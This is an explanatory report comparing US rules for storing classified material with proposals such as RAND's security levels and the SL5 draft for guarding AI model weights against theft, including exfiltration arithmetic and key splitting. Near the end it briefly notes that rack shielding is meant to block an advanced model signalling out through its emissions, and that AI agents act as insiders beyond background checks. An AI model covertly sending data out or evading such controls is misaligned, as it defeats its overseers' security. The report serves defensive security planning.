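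Vetting has missed people who were already working for another country. Johnson had been a KGB agent for about eight years when he went to Orly and received his Top Secret clearance. Myers moved to a cleared job at the State Department in 1985, after Cuba had recruited him and told him to seek one. Ana Montes trained as an agent in Cuba the same year. She spied for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba. Later checks on cleared staff have sometimes worked better. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine lie-detector test in October 1995. The CIA and FBI then watched him and examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996.

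The need-to-know rule limits how much classified information one dishonest person can get. It works best when people have to ask a colleague for a file and explain why they need it. It is much weaker in a shared vault, or on a network where thousands of people can open the same folders, unless the system itself enforces the limits.

A two-person rule requires two people to stay close together so that neither can remove or copy material unseen. It would probably have stopped Johnson and might have prevented the confusion at Los Alamos, but it is expensive. By 1994 the director of central intelligence had dropped it for his programs, which saved staff on some contracts, while some especially restricted military programs kept it. After Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency said it would require two people for certain work by system administrators. The rule does little to stop people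 from disclosing what they remember. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, for example, wrote out secret information from memory for FBI agents posing as Russians.

Criminal penalties also vary a great deal. Hoffman received 30 years for attempted espionage, though nothing he wrote reached Russia. Nicholson's son Nathaniel met Russian officers in several countries on his imprisoned father's behalf and received probation and community service. The main espionage statutes date from 1917 and do not mention classification, and Herbig recommends revising them. Heavy penalties give prosecutors leverage in plea bargains. Montes cooperated as part of one and told the FBI about Marta Velazquez, the friend who had recruited her.

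Harsh punishment for mistakes can discourage staff from reporting them. Baker and Hamilton wanted the department to end its "zero tolerance" policy so that staff could report security incidents without fear of undue reprisals. Four years later, union officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*) that missing drives were not uncommon and that many employees kept quiet about them for fear of retaliation. The union had an interest in saying so, but the system depends on prompt reports, and fear of reporting weakens it.

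### What changed after the losses

Most reforms have concerned people, records and computers. The Walker case led to the creation of the research center that produced Herbig's study. The Defense Investigative Service changed its audits after it learned how Acme had deceived it. In October 2011, after Manning's disclosures, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on the security of classified networks. The order required agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats. infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) reported that ISOO had joined the government-wide oversight that the order created.

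The electronic lock, the largest improvement to the containers themselves, did not follow any publicly known theft from an approved container in the United States. In the fiscal 1994 appropriations act, Congress required it for new purchases. The Joint Security Commission accepted new locks on new containers but strongly opposed replacing locks already installed, because it found no evidence of a threat to justify the cost. One West Coast contractor expected to pay more than $7.3 million to replace all its locks.

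The Department of Defense went further than the commission wanted. Its 1995 proposal ranked the locks already in use by the sensitivity of the material they secured and the protection around it, and required the highest-priority locks to be replaced immediately.

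## Proposals to guard model weights like classified material

Congress required the new locks without a known burglary, and the proposals for guarding model weights are mostly precautions too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. Neither leak is publicly known to have involved a burglary. RAND was more worried about future models, which foreign governments might want badly enough to send hackers, spies or even armed raiders. Most later proposals use the security levels the report introduced.

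### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as attacking outdated software. Seven involve physical access, from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Another five work through people, such as bribing an employee or getting an agent hired.

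RAND then divided attackers into five groups by their resources and asked the experts how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. The experts gave the strongest states a better than 80 percent chance of success with either bribery or a planted job applicant. They gave the group that includes criminal syndicates a 60 to 80 percent chance with bribery and 20 percent or less with a planted applicant. These are rough averages, and the experts disagreed much more about physical and human methods than about hacking.

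Each security level is the protection needed to stop one group of attackers, and it includes everything required at the levels below:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data center, with guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guards, entry only for authorized people, and a visitor log |
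| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public area; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | People and electronic systems guarding every route; no phones or laptops near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody alone with the system; frequent inspections of the equipment; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence |

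RAND suggests hourly sweeps for SL3, which is more frequent than the inspection of a Top Secret container every two hours. However, the sweeps are for finding people in the building, while the inspections are for checking the container. The physical measures for SL3 don't specify how long doors must resist a break-in or how quickly guards must arrive, so a data center with two locked doors and guards half an hour away could comply. At SL4 the guards' travel time matters less, because they must already be watching every route.

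Under SL5, any system that holds or can access the weights needs protection equivalent to that for sensitive compartmented information at the Top Secret level. For details, RAND refers companies to the SCIF specifications, which include the 5-minute and 15-minute response times. RAND does not think the government has to accredit the site.

Much of the protection at the higher levels is digital. At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, a company can keep the weights on a network with no outside connection and let at most 50 gigabytes leave it each month by any route, or it can keep them in special hardware that runs the model but cannot release the weights. RAND expected public services to need this hardware but knew of no existing version.

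RAND offers the security levels (SLs) as benchmarks and does not claim they are a complete standard. The experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

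The 2024 report covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same approach to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, with 44 attack vectors and another set of five levels. An engineer can give away a valuable method in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so neither a vault nor a limit on outgoing data would protect it. The paper mainly proposes compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, which resembles the need-to-know rule for classified information. At the top two levels, this could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would dislike these conditions, and some might leave for a competitor without them. RAND leaves each organization to decide which of its methods are valuable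 enough to justify these measures.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into draft rules. Version 0.1 was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, and published in March 2026. The task force's members include national security officials and staff from AI laboratories, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft's acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

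The task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within about six months of deciding to. Because a company cannot build a shielded data center or design a new chip in six months, the draft concentrates on work that must start years ahead and leaves most ordinary computer security to existing standards.

The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a laboratory whose models do most of its research. Such a laboratory would earn more from that research than from selling access to the models, so it could better afford to cut the models off from the internet.

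Under the draft, each company decides which of its models are "covered models" that need SL5 protection, whereas in the classification system a government official decides what needs protection. A company that did not want to pay for SL5 could set its threshold high enough that none of its models qualified.

For buildings, the draft adopts "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, the rules for SCIFs. The subset depends on whether a company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. Soundproof walls, for example, help protect conversations about research but do little to protect weights. The task force has not yet specified the requirements for each case. It suggests that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centers.

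Every computer with a network path to protected information must be inside a protected area called a Red Zone. Areas with no such path are called Black Zones and can be in the same building. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an employee inside.

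The draft follows the SCIF rules in some respects and changes them in others:

| | SCIF in the United States | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the site | A government official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Who may be inside unescorted | People with a clearance and access to the intelligence | People at the company's highest vetting level, with at least two present |
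| Alarm response, open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with Security-In-Depth | 5 minutes |
| Alarm response, closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Encrypted lines leaving the room | No protected conduit required | Protected conduit for all traffic from the systems that hold covered models |

The draft's response times match those in the SCIF rules, but it does not include the exception that allows a slower response when a facility has outer layers of protection, such as fences and building access controls. The draft requires these layers around a Red Zone. The task force may have wanted a stricter rule, or it may have left out the exception when it summarized the specifications.

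It also copied the definitions of open and closed storage almost unchanged, so a company has to work out how they apply to a hall of servers that run all night. The servers hold the weights outside any approved container, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply.

The draft does not specify who should respond to the alarm. A company would need an equivalent of the person who inspects a SCIF after an alarm, presumably two employees at its highest vetting level who live nearby and can be reached at night.

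### What the draft adds

A SCIF mostly keeps outsiders away from the material, but people with access can read it and, if dishonest, copy it. Most of the task force's additions limit what people and computers can do inside.

Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone below the highest vetting level, including repair technicians and employees only one level down, needs a constant escort. Two people must also approve operations on covered models, and at least one must be an employee with special responsibility for the weights. This is stricter than the intelligence agencies' own practice was by 1994.

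The protected network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, including distant offices, through encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

This network contains smaller, isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. Each occupies a single site and holds the computers that train, run or otherwise work directly on covered models. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody can write and try out programs inside an enclave. Models can still design and run research experiments, but the experiments run outside the enclave.

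Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The company sets the limit low enough that copying the weights would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed. This works only if the weights are much larger than the results that researchers need to take out. The task force has not chosen a figure, since the right limit depends on the size of the model. Data too large to send within the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that employees carry under guard. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the machines would have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

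Other additions protect against spying from outside the room. Computers give off faint radio signals, and someone nearby with the right equipment can sometimes reconstruct what they are processing. The countermeasures, which governments call TEMPEST, include shielding the whole Red Zone. The draft also requires computers that process covered models to be kept in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion. Besides stopping spies, the shielding is meant to block an advanced model that might send messages out by varying its computer's emissions. The task force has not decided whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

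The draft also requires AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer, and to detect physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully qualify, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because they depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection. Commercial chip makers also do not claim to stop physical attacks. A company that wants better chips has to persuade a maker to include these features early in the design.

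### Private vetting and self-approval

The draft lists several unresolved problems, including whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in data that a laboratory brings in from outside, and whether two layers of encryption are enough to protect long-distance lines from the strongest states. The most important problem may be choosing trustworthy employees, because the company relies on them to follow the two-person rule, escort others and look after the weights.

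Companies cannot issue government clearances, so the task force designed a private substitute with five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the company checks it against sources that private investigators may lawfully use. At the top two levels, it also interviews the employee and references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees at higher levels accept more restrictions, such as limits on later jobs and requirements to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel.

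In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) explained why the task force was looking for an alternative to clearances. She considered the government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry. The laboratories also employ many foreign citizens, some in jobs where they would be hard to replace. She thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce productivity too much. These are her own judgments from working with the companies, and she described her figures on foreign staff as informal.

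A private background check is probably weakest against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. If a foreign intelligence service sent a talented engineer with a real degree, a clean record and honest references, a private investigator would find nothing wrong. The only warning might be in an intercepted message or a defector's account, which the government might have and the company would not. RAND's experts thought the strongest states would very probably succeed in placing such a person at a company with basic security.

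Government vetting can also miss spies, as it did with Myers and Montes. A company without access to government files would probably do worse. The two-person rule helps because one planted engineer cannot act alone, but a state willing to spend $1 billion could try to plant or recruit two.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has inherent limits and suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They also do not know how far companies may monitor their staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, or how to screen employees in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

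The draft's other weakness is that a company approves its own sites, which a defense contractor may not do. The company officer who decides may have colleagues waiting to start a training run. That officer would have an incentive to be lenient, as does a commander who judges his own base's Security-In-Depth and also pays for its guards. RAND's top level did not require government accreditation either. The task force lists as an open question whether a company's own certificate gives meaningful assurance. Even without government accreditation, an outside inspector whom the company could not overrule would give more assurance.

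### Government data centers and new standards

Another proposal, from the Institute for Progress, would give the government a much larger role through a national program to make SL5 possible within two or three years. Its writers, who had also worked on RAND's report, argue that companies will not spend enough on security on their own. A company suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and it may fall behind competitors that spend less.

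The plan has three stages for buildings:

1. Government agencies study whether SL5 data centers are feasible, including whether they could upgrade existing sites.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds or funds small prototypes that can run finished models but not train large ones.
3. The government builds full-scale data centers with private partners, for tens of billions of dollars, and keeps ownership of them.

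A company could also use the prototypes if it discovered after training that a model was more dangerous than expected. It could move the model to one immediately, whereas building its own secure site might take years.

IFP also wants the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to run test attacks on important AI systems every quarter. They would use hacking, physical break-ins and real employee credentials, as a foreign intelligence service might. These tests could supply evidence that is missing for classified storage, since a team could find out in one night whether guards arrive in time. The agencies would probably keep the results secret, so the public would still have to trust them.

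IFP proposes running the full-scale sites like the Energy Department's national laboratories, which the government owns and private organizations operate. At Los Alamos, that arrangement left it unclear who was responsible for the emergency team's security. An SL5 data center involving several agencies, a laboratory and a cloud company would need a clearer division of responsibility.

Other groups concentrate on adapting existing standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, surveys widely used security standards for gaps in how they apply to data centers that train advanced models. It concludes that the standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training. For example, they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, while training produces enormous traffic between the machines inside,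 often too much for the usual monitoring tools. They also do not sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a laboratory saves during a long training run. A stolen checkpoint is a working copy of the model as it was at that stage.

The foundation found that physical security standards for data centers rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites. It proposes adding requirements for AI to an existing catalog of federal security controls. The SL5 Task Force drafted most of its standard as additions to the same catalog.

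The government's own work has so far been more limited. The administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal computer security guidance, published a first draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026). The draft compares AI data centers with the supercomputers that scientists use, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, staff and suppliers to a related project. The public could comment on it until September 25, 2026.

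Their draft therefore offers no equivalent of ICD 705 for AI data centers. The draft is also voluntary for private companies. A laboratory that wants to know how quickly guards should reach its servers must still adapt the SCIF rules itself or use the SL5 draft.

The June 2026 presidential directive that DiMolfetta reported may speed this up, because agencies can hardly guard privately owned data centers without some agreement on what counts as good protection. But an order to agencies does not by itself require a private laboratory to build a Red Zone or hire guards who can arrive within five minutes.

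### What the laboratories do

Outsiders cannot easily check how AI companies guard their weights. The companies have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed description would help a thief, and RAND's SL4 includes keeping such details confidential. The public evidence is mostly the companies' general commitments and estimates by people who work with them.

AI companies' security commitments were modest when IFP reviewed them. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals but not criminal syndicates or dishonest employees. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies often, so this may no longer be accurate. A company can also protect its weights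 better than it has promised to.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and some were much lower. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a laboratory that permitted this had not finished SL2, even if its data center was physically secure.

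Her estimate is informal and more than a year old, but IFP also found that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the strongest states. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers current best practice insufficient for SL5 and thinks laboratories will probably automate much of their research before they reach that level.

It is therefore unlikely that any laboratory was keeping its main models to classified standards in 2025, because RAND requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence only at SL5. An agency that runs a model on a classified network, however, has to protect the computers under government rules, so its copy of the weights may be in an accredited room while the company's copies are in an ordinary data center.

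## Which parts of the system carry over to model weights

The storage rules suit encrypted drives that hold copies of the weights nobody is using. They also suit the keys that decrypt those drives, if the laboratory also adopts the rules the government uses for its own cryptographic keys. They only partly fit the copies loaded on accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, where the weights have to stay for the model to work.

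The calculations below assume a model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, stored at one byte each. That is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. In 2024 RAND noted that some frontier models had reached that size.

### An offline copy on a drive

A terabyte of model weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. To steal the drive from a safe, a thief has to come to the building, open the container and get away, as he would for a folder of papers. Few people need this copy of the weights, so the safe can stay shut for weeks. A container, an alarm and guards can therefore protect it almost as they protect a Top Secret report. The SL5 draft would make such drives more common, because it calls for large transfers between sites to be made on encrypted media. The drives would have to be stored at each end, as the courier envelopes were at Orly.

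A thief who takes unencrypted weights, though, can use them just as well after the owner finds out, so he has less reason than a spy copying a war plan to open the lock without damaging it.

In that respect weights resemble cash. The DoD Lock Program's *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements for Classified Information and AA&E* lists the Defense Department's requirements for cash alongside those for secrets. Amounts below $50,000 can go in a Class 5 container. Larger sums need a vault or a safe with the commercial rating TL-30, which means it resists common tools for 30 minutes. The list for cash does not include Class 6 containers, which can hold Top Secret papers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a laboratory that followed the rules for cash would need at least a TL-30 safe. But the TL rating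 measures resistance to tools, not to patient work on the lock, which an approved container resists better. Putting an approved container inside a strong room would protect against both.

A private laboratory may have trouble buying a GSA-approved container, because the DoD Lock Program's instructions for ordering through GSA's supply channel are written for government employees and contractors. A laboratory with no government contract would probably have to use a commercial safe instead.

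A 15-minute response is too slow to stop a forced entry into a Class 5 container. That may be tolerable for papers, but guards have to arrive before an intruder reaches unencrypted weights, so the laboratory would need outer sensors with strong doors behind them, or guards on the site.

Copying the data also takes time, but a thief who takes the drive can do it elsewhere. Copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second and about 83 minutes at 200 megabytes per second.

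A safe also protects only the copy inside it. RAND points out that a thief can still get the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. From SL3 upward, it recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed places, allowing at most 20 people to make copies, and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. Training makes this harder because every checkpoint is another copy. Locking one drive in a Class 5 cabinet achieves very little if last week's checkpoint is on an ordinary server. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strong access controls on the places that store checkpoints.

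### The keys that unlock the weights

If the laboratory encrypts the drive, a thief needs the key too, which makes the drive much less attractive. But the key is far easier to carry. RAND asks for encryption of at least 256-bit strength from SL2 upward, and a 256-bit key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough to copy onto a sticky note.

The government has long stored keys for its encrypted communications, and it calls the keys and related equipment communications security (COMSEC) material. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, requires an office to keep encryption equipment in an approved safe, vault or secure room while the key is loaded. If the equipment is kept elsewhere, the office must remove the key whenever no cleared person is watching and either lock it in an approved safe or put it in a separate room. A thief gains little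 from an encryption device without its key and cannot use the key without messages to decrypt.

The Defense Department similarly matches the protection of a metal key to what the key opens. According to the DoD Lock Program, keys to its two most sensitive categories of weapons need a Class 5 container, while keys to the less sensitive categories need only a box of reasonably thick steel. A laboratory that followed this principle would protect the key to its best model at least as well as the model itself.

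The government protects its most sensitive cryptographic keys with a control that it does not generally require for Top Secret papers. A U.S. Air Force instruction for communications security (COMSEC) users applies a two-person rule to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. The storage container also has two combination locks, so neither person can open it alone if each knows only one combination.

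A laboratory can get the same result with arithmetic. The SL5 draft suggests enforcing two-person approval through "split knowledge", in which nobody has the whole key. In the simplest version, the laboratory generates a random string of bits as long as the key and gives it to one custodian. The other custodian gets

second share = key XOR first share

XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying it to the two shares recovers the key. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for any possible key there is exactly one value of the other share that would produce it. The shares can be kept in safes in separate buildings.

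Splitting the key between two custodians increases the risk of losing it. If either custodian loses a share and there is no copy, the weights on the drive can't be recovered. At SL5, RAND also rules out backup ways of recovering a key, since a thief could use them too. A laboratory would probably want several encrypted drives with different keys and custodians, so that a fire in one safe doesn't destroy the weights.

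What the laboratory should do after a theft depends on what the thief took:

- **Only the key.** The laboratory re-encrypts its copies with a new key, and the stolen one no longer opens anything. This works like changing the combination of a safe.
- **Only the encrypted drive.** A new key doesn't help, because the stolen drive still opens with the old one. The laboratory has to re-encrypt the copies it wants to keep, then destroy every copy of the old key before the thief gets it.
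- **Both.** The thief has the weights, and nothing the laboratory does to its own copies will change that.

The drive and its key should therefore be in different places with separate alarms, so that the first alarm gives the laboratory time to act before the thief reaches the second place. Secrecy also matters to the thief again, because if he copies an encrypted drive without anyone noticing, the laboratory has no reason to destroy the key, and he can wait years for a chance to steal it. The 20 man-hours of resistance to surreptitious entry are useful here, though they do little against a thief in a hurry.

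A working cluster needs its keys all the time, so nobody can lock them away each evening. According to STIG Viewer, the COMSEC rules allow offices to store and operate small equipment, with its key loaded, inside an IPS cabinet, the approved container for running computers. The Army sought to buy one with 24 units of rack space, according to SAM Daily (2016), a site that reposts government purchase notices. The cabinet weighed 1,600 pounds and cooled its contents by drawing room air through with the doors closed. It would be ample for the machines that hold a laboratory's keys, or for the encryption devices on the lines between its sites.

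Locking up the key server does not protect the weights from someone who controls the computers that use the keys, because he can copy the weights once those computers decrypt them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes closing this gap by giving each accelerator its own key store, which the surrounding computer could not read. The accelerator would decrypt the weights only inside itself and might erase its secrets if it detected tampering. Such chips would apply the principle of classified storage at a much smaller scale, with a container and an alarm in the same package.

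### Weights on running accelerators

According to the DoD Lock Program's *Information Processing System (IPS) Containers*, servers can run inside an IPS cabinet with the doors closed and nobody present. This probably makes it the closest thing in the classified system to a safe for a running AI model, although heat is a problem.

NAVFAC's *GSA Class 5 IPS Containers*, a data sheet from the Navy's facilities engineering command, gives the minimum airflow of a fan in each of the four standard sizes. WBDG, a website of federal building guidance, carries a model specification that takes 10 °C as a typical temperature rise inside an equipment cabinet. Together these give a rough figure for the heat that one fan removes:

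| Equipment | Rack space | Minimum airflow per fan | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS cabinet, Size I | 13 units | 105 cubic feet a minute | 0.6 kW per fan |
| IPS cabinet, Size II | 26 units | 230 | 1.3 kW per fan |
| IPS cabinet, Size III (wider) | 13 units | 230 | 1.3 kW per fan |
| IPS cabinet, Size IV (wider) | 26 units | 400 | 2.3 kW per fan |

Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centers, says that some organizations now put 100 kW or more of computing into a single rack. The company benefits from high estimates, but even half that power would be far more than these cabinets could handle. Removing 100 kW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 17,500 cubic feet of air a minute, or 44 of the largest fans. A maker could use liquid cooling instead, but the openings for the pipes would have to resist entry as well as the rest of the cabinet does.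 At 240 volts, 100 kW also requires more than 400 amps, and the cables for that current would not fit through the one-inch power opening in GSA's 2004 specification.

An agency might be able to run a small model on classified data overnight with the whole system inside an approved container. Two of the largest fans could cool about 4.6 kW, which might be enough for one server with a few accelerators.

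### Open or closed storage

Under the SL5 draft, a working AI cluster can only count as open storage, except for small systems in IPS cabinets, because AI racks don't fit in approved containers. The 15-minute response for closed storage will therefore seldom apply.

Under the federal rules for Top Secret material the inference is too strong. A cluster too large for a cabinet could still qualify for 15 minutes in two ways:

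- **A vault.** If the company built the hall as a vault, an alarm with a 15-minute response would be enough.
- **Security-In-Depth.** Most large data centers already have fences, cameras and guards, so getting the longer limit this way would be the easier route.

Neither makes a slow guard response safe. A vault wall delays a thief, so a 15-minute response may be reasonable there. With Security-In-Depth alone, someone who gets into the hall can reach the racks immediately, and 15 minutes may be enough to attach a device. The SL5 draft seems right to leave the exception out.

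The alarm may be a bigger problem than the response time. The SCIF rules are written for rooms that are empty for some hours, when the motion sensors are on. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Technicians may therefore be in the hall at any time of night, and a motion sensor can't distinguish a technician from a thief in the same uniform. Two authorized people also can't see most of a hall with a thousand racks. A laboratory would have to rely more on switches in the rack doors, a record of who is allowed to open which rack, and cameras to check each opening against that record.

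An intruder in a data hall would probably do better to plant a device and leave than to steal a server. If the laboratory encrypts its disks, and the accelerators lose the contents of their memory soon after the power goes off, a stolen server might give him nothing he can read. If he plants a device, a guard who arrives in five minutes finds a hall that looks undisturbed. SCIF rules require an inspection after an alarm. In a data hall, that would mean searching a thousand racks for something perhaps the size of a thumb, with the machines either switched off at great expense or still running with the device in place. The Foundation for American Innovation says the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. A laboratory should settle this before the first alarm, for example by agreeing which racks it will shut down and for how long.

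### Limiting bandwidth as a form of delay

A safe delays a thief by making him work. A limit on how fast data can leave a building delays him by making him wait:

copying time = bits to copy ÷ bits per second

Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying the example model's 8 trillion bits takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes. To make the transfer take 20 hours, the figure for surreptitious entry into an approved container, the laboratory would have to cap the connection at about 111 megabits per second, which is as fast as many home internet connections.

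The comparison with a safe flatters the cap for several reasons. A thief can first shrink the weights by storing each one less precisely. RAND says that versions with 4 bits per parameter still perform decently, and recommends assuming that a thief will copy them. He might also take only part of the model. Many large models consist of partly separate networks called experts, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Finally, a building may have more than one line out. The table shows what this does to a cap of 111 megabits per second on each line:

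| What the thief copies | Size | One exit | Ten exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| All the weights, 4 bits each | 4 trillion bits | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 1 trillion bits | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |

The laboratory therefore has to cap the combined data rate across all exits and set that cap for the smallest copy worth stealing. For a 20-hour delay in the last case, the combined rate would have to stay below about 14 megabits per second.

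The most serious omission is the alarm. If copying the weights takes twenty hours and somebody notices in the first hour, an operator can cut the network connection in seconds, before most of the weights are gone. If nobody notices, the thief has everything by the next day. Noticing the theft is the slow part on a network, especially if the thief hides the weights in traffic that looks normal, whereas a motion sensor guarding a safe detects most intruders quickly and the delay is in getting people there.

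Much lower caps can work without an alarm. At about 254 kilobits per second, copying out the example model would take a year. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is stricter and limits total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is about 2.5 kilobits, or roughly 50 words of plain text, per second. That could be enough for a few researchers but not for a public service with millions of users.

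In another example, RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. Someone who controlled all 50 could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 percent of a one-terabyte model and far above the 1 percent limit. A 4-bit copy would take ten months. Controlling 50 accounts is hard, but a spy with administrator rights might manage it.

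RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work under a low cap on outgoing data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining experimental results before sending them out. That would suit a laboratory that uses its models mainly for its own research, but a company that sells answers to the public has to let most of them out.

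A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A person who takes a one-terabyte drive out of the building in 15 minutes moves data at almost 9 gigabits per second, 80 times faster than the 111-megabit cap allows. The cap is useful only if the facility controls who leaves with a drive, and the traditional parts of the system, such as locks, guards and exit searches, do that well.

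### The case against the template

Many people in computer security would object that the system for storing classified information guards against the wrong threat, since a hacker on another continent does not pass a wall, trip a motion sensor or meet a guard. The known leaks give this some support. RAND cites press reports about a language model from Meta that appeared online in 2023 and a leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. A faster guard force isn't an obvious remedy for either. A laboratory with a limited budget could easily spend too much on concrete walls because inspectors can see them.

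The objection is convincing for a laboratory whose weights are on computers with a path to the internet, as was probably true of all the leading laboratories in 2025. It weakens as the network becomes more isolated. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection. According to RAND's account of press reports, the people behind the Stuxnet computer virus set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with the virus on a USB device. Walls and guards matter once remote attack becomes difficult, because a capable state will then send a person.

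Physical access also defeats many digital defenses. One of RAND's examples is research from 2008 that showed how to recover encryption keys from a computer's memory. Physical and digital protections each stop attacks that the other misses, so a laboratory that wants to stop the strongest states needs both. RAND says that spending more on one kind of protection does not make up for a gap in another.

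A harder objection is that the owner of stolen weights can't recall them or make them out of date. Running them is also cheap, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's 2024 estimate. The thief needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Supporters of the template can reply that a known theft still allows a response. If a developer knows that a hostile state has stolen a model that is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find and fix those flaws first. Governments can watch for the stolen model's use and strengthen their defenses where it is most capable. The investigation may also find the security gap and prevent a second theft, which is important because the next model will probably be better. As new models appear, the stolen one loses some of its value.

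This reply is right, but it doesn't justify the "deter and detect" standard. If a stolen model helps its user make a pathogen, fixing the defenses might take years, and the release of a better model soon afterward may not help much. As with a warhead design, the laboratory has to stop the thief before he leaves, so a patrol every two hours is a poor fit for unencrypted weights.

Model weights may also need more users than a Top Secret file, which may have a dozen readers. At SL3, RAND proposes letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a capped output, and up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Locks would not keep these people out, since they all have a legitimate reason for access. Much of the software that researchers use to debug and study models needs full access to the weights, so it would break these rules.

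Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, as insiders because of that autonomy. The storage rules were not written for insiders of this kind. A laboratory may have thousands of agents working inside the protected network at night. They don't trip motion sensors, and the background check in the SL5 draft can't be applied to them. Only limits on what software can do and how much data can leave would apply.

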